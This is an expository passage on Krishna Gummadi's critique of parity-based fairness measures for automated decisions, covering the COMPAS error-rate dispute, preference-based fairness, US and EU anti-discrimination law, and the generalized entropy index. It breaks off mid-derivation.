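# Krishna Gummadi on the limits of parity-based fairness definitions

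## The COMPAS risk scores and three measures of discrimination

Parity-based fairness definitions are statistical tests for automated decisions. Each requires a decision rule to treat social groups, such as men and women, equally, to produce equal outcomes for them, or to make mistakes about them at equal rates. Researchers developed many of these tests in the 2010s, when lenders, employers and courts were adopting software that learns from records of past decisions.

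Krishna Gummadi, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, helped formulate several of the tests and has argued that no single test settles whether an algorithm discriminates. He did most of this work with others, especially Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez. The papers and lecture slides in which he makes this argument date from 2015 to about 2020, so they reflect his views at that time.

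### The definition and its four parts

Gummadi calls his working definition of discrimination a first approximation. In slides from a winter 2018/19 course at his institute, MPI-SWS, to discriminate means to "wrongfully impose a relative disadvantage on persons" based on their membership in a salient social group, such as a race or gender. A program can apply this definition only after someone defines four of its terms in ways that can be checked against data: the salient group, "based on", the relative disadvantage and the wrongful imposition.

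Gummadi leaves the choice of groups to anti-discrimination law. "Based on" can be read in several ways, since a decision rule could use group membership while it learns, while it decides, at both stages or at neither. He first counted any relative disadvantage to any group as wrongful, and later loosened this standard by asking what each group would prefer. He offers three measures of relative disadvantage.

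### Treatment, impact and mistreatment

The lecture plots 30 people, 15 from each of two groups, as points on a plane. A line called the decision boundary separates the people who are accepted from those who are rejected.

A person's sensitive attribute is their membership in a group that discrimination law protects. Disparate treatment occurs when someone's decision would change if only that attribute changed. If each group has its own line, 15 of the 30 people would get a different decision after switching groups, so the measure is 15/30, or 0.5. If everybody shares one line, it is 0. A rule avoids disparate treatment when P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x), where ŷ is the decision, x is a person's other features and z is the sensitive attribute. Gummadi regards this as the most intuitive of the measures, and a designer can satisfy it by keeping z out of the decision.

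Disparate impact means that groups receive the favourable decision at different rates. Parity requires P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1), where z is the sensitive attribute. One decision boundary in the lecture accepts 7 of 15 people in one group and 1 of 15 in the other, a gap of 0.4. Another accepts 7 and 6, reducing the gap to about 0.07. A rule can fail this test without using the sensitive attribute, because other features correlate with it. Gummadi gives the example of voter-ID laws in some US states.

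The third measure comes from his own group. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) introduced disparate mistreatment, in which groups suffer wrong decisions at different rates. Parity means P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1), where y is the true outcome. In the lecture's drawing, one line classifies 13 of 15 people correctly in one group and 9 of 15 in the other, a gap of about 0.27. A second line classifies 10 correctly in each group. This closes the gap but reduces the total number of correct decisions by two, because the first group loses three and the second gains one.

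A small example in the same paper shows that a rule can satisfy one measure and violate another. Three men and three women walk past the police, and two people in each group carry an illegal weapon. One rule stops two men and two women, so it has no disparate impact. But it has disparate mistreatment, because both men it stops are armed, while it stops one armed woman and one unarmed woman and lets the other armed woman pass. A different rule also stops two of each and makes the same mistakes in both groups, so it has neither disparate impact nor disparate mistreatment. But it has disparate treatment, because it stops a woman and ignores a man who match on both recorded features, which are whether a person has a suspicious bulge in their clothing and whether they are near a crime scene.

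Gummadi thinks the choice of measure depends on how far one can trust the labels, the recorded outcomes from which a rule learns. Past hiring decisions, for example, may reflect the prejudices of the people who made them. If so, nobody can say which decisions were mistakes, and it is reasonable to require equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Where the records show what happened, he prefers the mistreatment measure. A difference in outcomes may then have a good explanation, and Zafar and colleagues warn that forcing outcomes to be equal can mean rejecting qualified people.

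The advice is sensible, but it depends heavily on the labels being reliable. Gummadi treats records of reoffending as ground truth in the COMPAS case below, but they contain only the offences the authorities learned of. If police watch one group more closely, the labels will reflect that difference, and by his own criterion disparate impact would become a more suitable measure.

### Disparate impact as a legal doctrine

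The legal idea of disparate impact is much older than the statistical measure. In *Discrimination in Machine Decision Making*, slides posted for a spring 2018 course, Gummadi teaches it as a US doctrine for employment and housing that tests whether outcomes are proportional. He illustrates it with the 80% rule, which some American courts applied to employment in the 1970s and 1980s, and under which an employer who selects 50% of male applicants must select at least 40% of female applicants. The 80% figure is a rule of thumb. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) note in *Fairness Constraints* that anti-discrimination laws set no specific formula, though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, has supported the 80% rule.

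According to Gummadi, critics of the doctrine object that some disproportionate outcomes are justifiable. Supporters reply that employers can already defend such outcomes by proving business necessity, and that indirect discrimination would be very hard to detect without the doctrine.

Disparate impact as computer scientists define it covers only part of the first step in a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The Supreme Court read this liability into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the text in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is hostile to the doctrine, sets out how a claim now proceeds. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show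 that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Zafar and colleagues also try to account for business necessity. One version of their method selects the rule with the least disparate impact among those whose prediction loss is within a factor (1 + γ) of the best achievable, where γ reflects how much extra loss the business can bear. This uses predictive accuracy as a proxy for business necessity, though a court would examine much more than accuracy. The version also had a practical motive. On records of 41,188 bank customers, the method that put accuracy first reached parity by taking the favourable label away from people in the better-placed group without giving it to anyone else. Limits on individual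 losses allowed the designers to prevent this.

Federal support for the disparate-impact doctrine has shrunk drastically since Gummadi taught it. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical analysis by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights). The order told all agencies to give such enforcement low priority and told the Attorney General to repeal or amend the corresponding rules under Title VI, which covers programmes with federal funding, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Justice Department issued a rule rescinding parts of its Title VI regulations that December. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims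 Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Office of Legal Counsel took the most far-reaching position on June 9, 2026, when it said the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they permit liability for effects alone and so pressure employers to make race-based decisions. It would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

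None of this repeals the statute. The law firm Epstein Becker Green stresses in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. Some states are moving the other way. Lenders complain that New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. In September 2026 the housing group NFHA (2026) welcomed guidance from fourteen state attorneys general who intend to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. An American employer can therefore still face a disparate-impact suit, though probably not from a federal agency. The European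 Union's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination.

### What the COMPAS counts show

COMPAS is a commercial tool from Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It turns the answers to 137 questions into a score from 1 to 10, and judges and parole officers across the United States consult the score. Gummadi describes it in his slides as trained without race or gender, on the theory that black and white defendants with the same features would get the same score. It therefore does not discriminate by the first measure.

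The news organisation ProPublica collected the COMPAS scores of people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who reoffended within two years. In his lecture, Gummadi reduces the scores to two labels, high and low risk. The first four rows below are his counts, and the error rates are calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, high-risk label | 1,369 | 505 |
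| Reoffended, low-risk label | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, high-risk label | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low-risk label | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 0.45 | 349/1,488 = 0.23 |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 0.28 | 461/966 = 0.48 |
| False discovery rate | 805/2,174 = 0.37 | 349/854 = 0.41 |
| False omission rate | 532/1,522 = 0.35 | 461/1,600 = 0.29 |

(The slides print 0.29 for the false negative rate of black defendants and 0.40 for the false discovery rate of white defendants, both slight misroundings.)

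According to Gummadi, Northpointe defended the tool with the last two rows. The share of people labeled high-risk who did not reoffend is similar for both races, and the share of people labeled low-risk who did reoffend is fairly close. A judge can therefore give a high-risk label about the same weight whatever the defendant's race.

ProPublica looked at the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a high-risk label, compared with 23% of white defendants. The false negatives also favoured white defendants, with 48% of white reoffenders labelled low-risk compared with 28% of black reoffenders. Gummadi's answer to the question of who is right is "Both!" Northpointe divides the mistakes by the number of people given each label, while ProPublica divides the same mistakes by the number who did or did not reoffend.

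Comparing overall accuracy, as the lecture's drawing of mistreatment does, would have missed nearly all of this disparity. COMPAS correctly classifies 64% of black defendants and 67% of white defendants. One kind of error is more common among black defendants and the other among white defendants, so the differences largely cancel in the total. Anyone who measures mistreatment therefore has to choose which errors to count.

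It would be natural to hope for a better tool that satisfies both sides. Arithmetic stands in the way. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who in fact reoffend, and abbreviate the false positive, false negative and false discovery rates as FPR, FNR and FDR. In a group of n people, the tool correctly flags n × p × (1 − FNR) reoffenders. Among everyone it flags, there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong flags for each correct one, which gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the n × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend yields

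FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR).

In these data the base rate p is 0.51 for black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants, so p/(1 − p) is 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. If a new tool had a false discovery rate of 0.37 and a false negative rate of 0.28 in both groups, only p/(1 − p) would differ between them, and the false positive rates would have to be about 0.45 for black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants. Retraining the tool could not change those false positive rates while the base rates and the other two error rates stayed the same.

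By the same identity, achieving ProPublica's kind of equality would invalidate Northpointe's defence. If both groups had a false positive rate of 0.34 and a false negative rate of 0.38, roughly midway between their present figures, a high-risk label would be wrong for 34% of the black defendants who carry it and 46% of the white ones.

Gummadi relies on a general result proved by Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, that no useful but imperfect rule can equalise all four error rates across groups when base rates differ. According to his slides, at most two of the four can be equalised. The exceptions help little in practice. A perfect predictor makes no errors, and a rule that gives everybody the same label has equal false positive and false negative rates across groups but gives a judge no information.

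### Training a classifier to equalise its errors

A designer can still choose which equality to pursue and build it into the training. An ordinary classifier is trained to minimise total loss, and Gummadi's slides show how it can then make few errors for one group and many for another, even without any information on race. He considers maximising accuracy alone utilitarian, because it adds up individual outcomes and ignores how the errors fall across groups. His remedy is to keep the objective and add a constraint, so that training searches for the most accurate boundary among those whose error rates differ between groups by at most a small amount ε.

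That problem is hard to solve directly because the constraint is not convex, so the standard efficient methods do not apply. Zafar and colleagues replace the constraint with a proxy that assigns zero to everyone the rule classifies correctly and assigns everyone else a number based on their distance from the decision boundary. The method then keeps the covariance between these numbers and group membership close to zero. It can do this for false positives, false negatives or both. Known heuristics can be used on the resulting problem, but they are not guaranteed to find the best solution.

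Gummadi reports results for the Broward County data in *Engineering a Fair Future*, undated slides from about 2020. Without constraints, a classifier is 67% accurate, its false positive rate is 0.20 higher for black than for white defendants, and its false negative rate is 0.30 lower. With constraints, accuracy is 66% and the gaps shrink to 0.03 and 0.11. The paper gives nearly the same figures, except that the false positive gap without constraints is 0.18. The classifiers are the team's own models, which use age, gender, race, prior offences and the current charge, so the experiment shows what could be done with such data but did not change COMPAS itself.

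The gaps shrink enough to justify losing one point of accuracy. However, the false negative gap does not close, and Zafar and colleagues suspect that 2,639 training examples were too few. A rival method by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, which sets a separate threshold for each group, brought both gaps to about 0.01, with accuracy at 64.5%.

According to a footnote in the paper, which the slides leave out, every method in the COMPAS experiment could use race when making decisions as well as in training. The 66% therefore comes from a classifier capable of disparate treatment. The paper tests the stricter version, which uses the sensitive attribute in training but not in decisions, only on simulated data, where accuracy fell by about five more points. So the slide is not evidence that a race-blind rule would have done as well in Broward County.

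To equalise errors across races, designers "need race info in training", as Gummadi notes on the slide, because a program cannot shrink a gap between groups without data on who belongs to each. They can then leave race out of the finished rule, which meets the formal condition for avoiding disparate treatment. Using race in the rule could raise accuracy, according to another lecture in the MPI-SWS course. However, two defendants who differ only in race might then get different scores. Whether the law ever allows such group-specific decisions is a separate question.

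Even the stricter version may be less legally safe than Gummadi and his co-authors thought. They assumed that a rule avoids disparate treatment if it never uses the sensitive attribute as an input. But the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that facially neutral actions are also intentional discrimination when "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". That opinion concerns employment and the racial make-up of who gets hired or promoted, so it is unclear whether it applies to error rates in bail or parole. Read broadly, though, it would cover a designer who uses race in training to move the decision boundary, even if the finished rule doesn't use race as an input.

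## Separate decision rules for men and women

A decision rule that ignores sex can still reject every man. Zafar, Valera, Gummadi and colleagues (2017) show this with an invented population in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*. Each person has two features, one that predicts well which women deserve acceptance and another that does the same for men. The most accurate single rule for both sexes rejects all the men, including those who deserve acceptance. If the designer also requires equal acceptance rates, the best single rule achieves this by rejecting women who deserve acceptance, and it makes many more mistakes overall.

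The paper then applies separate decision rules to men and women. Both groups receive more favourable decisions than under the equal-acceptance rule, and the two rules together are more accurate than either single rule. However, using a different rule for each group is a clear case of disparate treatment. Zafar and colleagues think a ban on such rules can be too strict, and propose asking which rule each group would choose for itself.

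### Preferred treatment and preferred impact

A group's benefit, written B_z(θ), is the share of group z that receives the favourable decision under rule θ. For a bank, this could be the share of women who get a loan. A designer can also count only deserving people, for example by measuring the share who get bail among defendants who would not reoffend. The paper assumes that a group as a whole prefers the rule that gives it the larger benefit.

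Preferred treatment applies when each group z has its own group-specific rule θ_z. It requires

B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′) for all groups z and z′.

Men and women must each do at least as well under their own group's rule as they would under the other group's. The condition does not compare men's benefit with women's.

A drawing in the MPI-SWS course shows two groups of 15 people, each with its own decision rule. The rules accept 5 people in group A and 6 in group B, and neither rule would accept anyone from the other group. All 11 accepted people would be rejected if they switched groups, so disparate treatment is 11/30, or about 0.37. But nobody would gain by switching, so the rules satisfy preferred treatment.

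Preferred impact compares a rule θ with a chosen rule θ′ that gives all groups equal benefit. It requires

B_z(θ) ≥ B_z(θ′) for every group z.

Groups may end up with unequal benefits as long as none of them falls below what it would have had under θ′.

Preferred treatment comes from the economics of fair division, where a division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Zafar and colleagues apply the idea to groups and treat decision rules as the goods. Preferred impact draws on John Nash's bargaining problem of 1950, in which two parties can divide some extra resources if they agree and otherwise get a fallback, called the disagreement point. In preferred impact, the fallback is the equal-benefit rule.

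The bargaining analogy is fairly loose. Nash's solution is the single division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Preferred impact only requires that neither group lose, and the training procedure then picks the most accurate rule that qualifies. So the decision maker's interest in accuracy determines how the groups share the gains.

### The tragedy of parity

Gummadi uses the phrase "tragedy of parity" for cases in which equality leaves every group worse off. The course illustrates it with accuracy as the benefit. One decision boundary gets 13 of 15 people right in one group and all 15 right in the other. Another boundary gets 9 of 15 right in each. A test for equal accuracy selects the 9-and-9 boundary, which costs one group four correct decisions and the other group six. A preference test selects the unequal boundary, because both groups do better under it. (The slides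 print this condition with the inequality reversed, which would require each group to suffer at least as many errors as under parity.)

A designer who could use group membership could achieve parity with fewer errors by deliberately misjudging two people in the better-served group, which would make accuracy 13/15 in both groups. That would leave 26 correct decisions out of 30 instead of 18. Gummadi's objection, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality, would still apply because the misjudgements would harm two people and help nobody.

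### Training the rules and testing them

Zafar and colleagues train the rules for all groups together and look for the most accurate set that meets the chosen condition. Counting favourable decisions exactly makes this very hard, so they replace each count with a sum of max(0, θᵀx), where x is a person's features and θᵀx measures how far the person is from the decision boundary. People on the accepting side contribute their distance, and everyone else contributes zero. Known heuristics can then find a solution, as with the constrained training for COMPAS. But a few people far inside the boundary can contribute as much as many people just inside it, so a set of rules can meet the condition on the sums and still fail it on the actual counts.

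The team first tried the method on two artificial data sets, one of 20,000 people with straight decision boundaries and one of 4,000 people with curved ones. The accuracies were:

| Rule | Straight boundaries | Curved boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific, no fairness condition | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Preferred treatment | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Preferred impact | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Parity | 0.57 | 0.61 |

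The parity rule is barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right about half the time on these data. Preferred treatment loses almost no accuracy, but it also barely changes how often each group receives the favourable decision. With straight boundaries and no fairness condition, 16% of one group and 85% of the other received it. Under preferred treatment, the figures were 20% and 84%.

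Preferred impact benefits the groups more than parity does, but leaves the decision maker worse off. The parity rule accepted undeserving people in the worse-off group and rejected deserving people in the better-off group. The preferred-impact rule made only the first kind of mistake, which for a bank would mean more loans to people who default. The preferred-impact rule also created envy, since the better-off group received 86% favourable decisions under its own rule and would have received 96% under the other group's.

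The comparison with parity is somewhat unfair because the parity rule had to give both groups equal benefit without using group membership in its decisions, while all the rules it was compared with could use it. The paper does not test group-specific rules with equal benefits, so some of the gap between 0.57 and 0.76 may come from using group membership rather than from giving up equality.

The real data came from COMPAS, the Adult census records (used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year) and the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme in 2012. On all three, group-specific rules trained without a fairness condition left at least one group better off under the other group's rule. With preferred treatment, neither group was better off under the other's rule, and accuracy was about the same. Preferred impact was more accurate than parity on all three datasets, with the largest gain on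 the stop-and-frisk data.

In the stop-and-frisk experiment, the unconstrained rules favoured black pedestrians, because police found weapons on 15% of the white people they stopped and only 3% of the black people. One likely explanation is that officers stopped black pedestrians on weaker grounds. The experiment treats being left alone as the benefit, but its data cover only people the police had already stopped.

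Requiring preferred treatment and preferred impact together worked less well, producing rules slightly less accurate than the parity rule on the Adult data. The best possible rules would be at least as accurate as the parity rule, because the parity rule itself satisfies both preference conditions, but trained rules can fall short of this. Zafar and colleagues suspect that splitting the data was partly responsible, since each group's rule is trained only on that group's records.

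### How little the conditions can require

Any shared rule satisfies preferred treatment, because θ_z and θ_z′ are then identical and no group can envy another's rule. Even a shared rule that rejects all the men passes. A designer can therefore use preferred treatment to judge when separate rules are acceptable, but not to show that a shared rule is unfair.

That rule would fail preferred impact if the equal-benefit rule accepts some men. But the strictness of this test depends on which equal-benefit rule the designer picks as the baseline. If the baseline rejects everyone, every group's benefit is zero, so any rule passes. If it accepts everyone, only a rule that also accepts everyone passes. Zafar and colleagues use the parity rule that their earlier method produces, which is a reasonable choice, though a different method could produce a different baseline.

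Another problem is that preferred impact cannot improve on parity when people compete for a fixed number of jobs. If an employer has places for exactly 20% of applicants, parity gives each group a 20% acceptance rate. No group can rise above 20% unless another falls below it, so only rules with equal acceptance rates satisfy preferred impact. The condition can improve on parity when the number of favourable decisions can grow, as with loans or bail.

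Zafar and colleagues concede that parity may sometimes be the "eventual goal" and the better notion of fairness. They also note that a rule can benefit a group even though some members would prefer a different rule. If the women's rule accepts ten women whom the men's rule would reject, and rejects five whom the men's rule would accept, more women are accepted overall, but those five would be better off under the men's rule.

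### Preferences of individuals

Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, object to group notions of fairness because a group can be content while the result is plainly unfair to someone in it. They require that no individual prefer anyone else's chances to their own. Formally, u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)) for every two people x and x′, where h(x) is the mix of outcomes that the classifier h gives x, and u is the value x places on it. This works well when tastes differ. Bob may receive a credit card with higher fees than Alice's and still prefer it because its rewards suit him.

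Requiring that nobody envy anyone else's treatment works badly for bail or loans, because nearly everyone wants the same decision and the only way to prevent all envy is to give everybody the same chance, whatever their record. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) make this objection in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, using the example of a careers fair. If a strong student gets an interview that a much weaker student also wanted, the weaker student may envy the stronger one, but the organisers have not discriminated.

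Kim and colleagues' alternative starts from individual fairness, an older idea that similar people should receive similar outcomes. It needs a measure d(i, j) of how different persons i and j are for the task at hand. Kim and colleagues allow i's outcome to differ from j's by more than d(i, j) if i likes their own outcome at least as much as some outcome within that limit. Three equally qualified students with different favourite employers can then each interview with their favourite, which strict individual fairness would forbid.

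When everyone wants the same decision, however, the condition is no looser than ordinary individual fairness. Let π(i) be i's chance of getting bail. The condition requires π(i) to be at least π(j) − d(i, j), and the same must hold with i and j swapped, so the two chances may differ by at most d(i, j). For COMPAS, someone would therefore still have to settle the hardest question of which defendants are alike.

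*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) includes a proof, within its own formal framework, that equal average utility across groups rules out envy between people who differ only in a protected attribute. This fits the 2017 paper's description of envy-freeness as a looser requirement than parity.

### Separate models in medicine

*Decoupled Classifiers for Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (2017), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, shows how to train a separate classifier for each group and combine them under a shared fairness goal, but leaves open whether anyone should use such classifiers. *Fairness without Harm* (2019), by Ustun, Liu and Parkes, argues for using them in medicine, where patients want a correct diagnosis more than a favourable one. It keeps the idea of group preferences but measures benefit by accuracy. Each group's model must be at least as accurate for that group as any other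 group's model, and at least as accurate as a pooled model that ignores group membership. The pooled model is a clearer fallback than a parity rule, because it is what patients would get if they declined to state their sex or ethnicity.

Their example has two groups of about 600 people in which the same signs point to opposite diagnoses. Separate models misdiagnose 33% of each group, while a pooled model misdiagnoses 33% of the slightly larger group and 67% of the smaller one. Forcing the pooled model to be equally accurate for both groups makes it wrong for 50% of each. This helps the smaller group, but both do worse than with separate models.

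Ustun and colleagues also tested the 2017 training method against their accuracy-based conditions. On the Adult data, it left two violations with separate models for one attribute and three with a separate model for each of 12 groups defined by sex, immigrant status and marital status. Their own method left none. They attribute such failures partly to the substitute that the 2017 method uses in training. Separating people by sex alone could also satisfy women as a whole but still leave smaller groups, such as unmarried immigrant women, with reason for envy.

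Adding sex to a medical model can hurt some of the people the model is meant to help. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, added age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea. Total error on the training data fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Training a separate model for each group did not always prevent such harm, since small groups provide little data. In one of their six medical data sets, separate training increased the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%.

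Such harm is hard to check for. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) considered 13,337 hospital patients in four groups defined by age and race. They asked whether adding those attributes improved predictions of long stays by at least 0.2 percentage points for every group. In the worst case, any statistical test would give the wrong answer at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A hospital could therefore have no reliable way to show that every group gains.

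Recent work has not removed these difficulties. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) lets an algorithm find its own groups in the data, partly because rules may forbid the use of sensitive attributes. This method can be more accurate than separate models for known groups. But the preference guarantee covers only the algorithm's groups, so women as a group might still prefer a different arrangement. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared a range of methods, including separate classifiers, on seven image data sets. Most did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ordinary model.

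### Whether the law allows group-specific rules

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that group-specific rules are often illegal, but argue that preferred treatment is "not vulnerable to being characterized as 'reverse discrimination'", because no group would gain by switching to another group's rule. In his slides, Gummadi similarly promises "No lowering the bar" to select favoured groups. This is a decent reply to a political complaint, but courts usually ask whether the decision maker treated the person differently because of sex or race.

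American employment law is the least permissive. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-off scores or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l)). The text makes no exception for cut-offs that every group prefers. An employer might argue that a hiring algorithm is not a test, or that two models with different weights are not two cut-offs, but relying on either argument looks risky.

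The Supreme Court had already rejected reasoning from group averages in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city's water and power department made women pay more into its pension plan than men because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistic but ruled against the department, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not live longer than the average man. A woman rejected under the women's rule who would have been accepted under the men's rule could bring a similar complaint, and it would be a poor defence to say that women as a group prefer their own rule.

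The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position on insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive required equal premiums for men and women but let member states keep exceptions where sound actuarial data showed a difference in risk. The Court struck down the exception, even where the data were sound, because it had no time limit and so defeated the directive's aim of equal premiums. Insurers had to stop using sex to set individual prices in new contracts from December 21, 2012. Sex-based pricing would also have failed preferred treatment, since young men would rather have paid young women's car premiums, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on whether either sex envied the other's prices.

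In at least one criminal case, a court has been more permissive. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to take sex into account, over the defendant's objection, because doing so made the scores more accurate. Gummadi's slides describe the tool as trained without gender, but the parties in *Loomis* disputed only how it used gender. The defendant relied on due process and did not bring an equal protection claim, so the ruling leaves the discrimination question largely open. A race-specific version would face a much stricter constitutional test.

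Some legal scholars read the law as more permissive than these rulings suggest. Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that using race to decide which other features an algorithm should rely on need not count as disparate treatment. That comes close to the invented case, which uses separate rules because different features are informative about men and women. Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that some race-conscious design choices are not discrimination, so they need no special justification as affirmative action. Both wrote before the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, which is far more hostile to race-conscious decisions in employment.

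Ustun and colleagues limit their proposal to fields where using sensitive attributes is legal and people benefit from accuracy. They consider parity the right standard for hiring and sentencing. These limits would exclude COMPAS and leave medicine as the most promising field for separate rules.

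## Ten people judged by two classifiers

Parity-based definitions sort algorithms into fair and unfair, which is little help to a bank that has to choose between two unfair ones. Such choices are common, because an imperfect rule usually cannot equalise every error rate at once. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018), which Gummadi co-wrote, adapts economists' indices of income inequality to measure which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair.

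MPI-SWS scheduled the paper for a lecture in Gummadi's course on 15 November 2018. The most common measure of unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates, such as their acceptance rates. In their slides, Speicher and colleagues point out that this gap ignores the sizes of the groups and misses unfairness among members of the same group. They add that it is unclear how to compute the gap for three groups or for outcomes other than yes and no.

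Group size affects the index that the paper recommends. Suppose that 70% of the people who should be rejected belong to group A and 30% to group B. One classifier is wrong about 80% of those in A and 60% of those in B, and another is wrong about 60% of those in A and 80% of those in B. The gap is 0.2 for both, but the index is 0.06 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second. The second is right about more of these people overall (34% compared with 26%), so the same gap is smaller relative to the average. But it is wrong about a larger share of the smaller group, and a minority may not consider that an improvement.

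### Benefits and the generalized entropy index

The index needs a number for how good each decision is for the person who receives it. A positive label here means the favourable decision, such as a loan or release on bail, whereas in the COMPAS counts it meant high-risk. A false positive is therefore someone who gets the favourable decision without deserving it. Person i's benefit is

b_i = ŷ_i − y_i + 1,

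where ŷ_i is the decision and y_i is the label the person deserves, both either 0 or 1. A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, an undeserved acceptance gives 2, and a wrongful rejection gives 0.

The paper measures how unequal these benefits are with the generalized entropy index. With its parameter α set to 2, the index for n people with average benefit μ is

E = (1/2n) × Σ [(b_i/μ)² − 1].

This is half the variance of the benefits, divided by the square of their average.

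Speicher and colleagues justify the index by the conditions, or axioms, it satisfies. It is zero when everyone has the same benefit. It doesn't change if people trade benefits with each other, if the population doubles with the same mix of benefits, or if every benefit doubles. Moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one lowers the index, as long as the first person doesn't end up with less than the second.

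The index also splits exactly into between-group and within-group unfairness, however people are grouped. Between-group unfairness is the index that would result if everyone had their group's average benefit. Within-group unfairness is a weighted sum of the index inside each group, where a group of n_g people with average benefit μ_g has the weight (n_g/n) × (μ_g/μ)². The Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of income inequality, does not split this way.

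### The ten people

The paper's example has ten people in three groups. The numbers in each cell follow the same order of people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved labels | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| First classifier: decisions | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| First classifier: benefits | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| First classifier: average benefit | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
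| Second classifier: decisions | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Second classifier: benefits | 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| Second classifier: average benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The overall average benefit is 1 under both classifiers, so the index is the sum of the squared benefits minus 10, all divided by 20. The squares add up to 14 for the first classifier and 16 for the second, which gives totals of 0.2 and 0.3.

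To find the between-group part for the first classifier, replace each benefit with the group average. The squares then add up to 2 × 1² + 4 × 1.25² + 4 × 0.75² = 10.5, so 0.025 of the 0.2 lies between groups. Of the remaining 0.175, group 2 contributes 0.1375 and group 3 contributes 0.0375. For the second classifier, nothing lies between groups, and each group contributes 0.1. (The paper's drawing of the split reverses the sign of the benefits. This swaps the averages of groups 2 and 3 but changes neither part.)

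The second classifier treats the groups equally on average but is more unfair to individuals than the first. However, the first classifier accepts 50% of every group, while the second accepts 50%, 25% and 75% of the three groups. If acceptance itself counted as the benefit, between-group unfairness would be 0 for the first classifier and 0.1 for the second. Which classifier is fairer to groups therefore depends on what counts as a benefit.

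The example is less useful for showing why the index is needed. The first classifier makes four mistakes and the second makes six, and whenever the average benefit is 1, the index is half the error rate. The slides have a better example, in which two classifiers each make four mistakes on eleven people. The classifier that wrongly rejects three people and wrongly accepts one has an index of 0.25. The other wrongly accepts three and wrongly rejects one, and has an index of 0.12.

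A little algebra explains the difference. Let e be the share of wrong decisions, and let d be the share of people wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. Then

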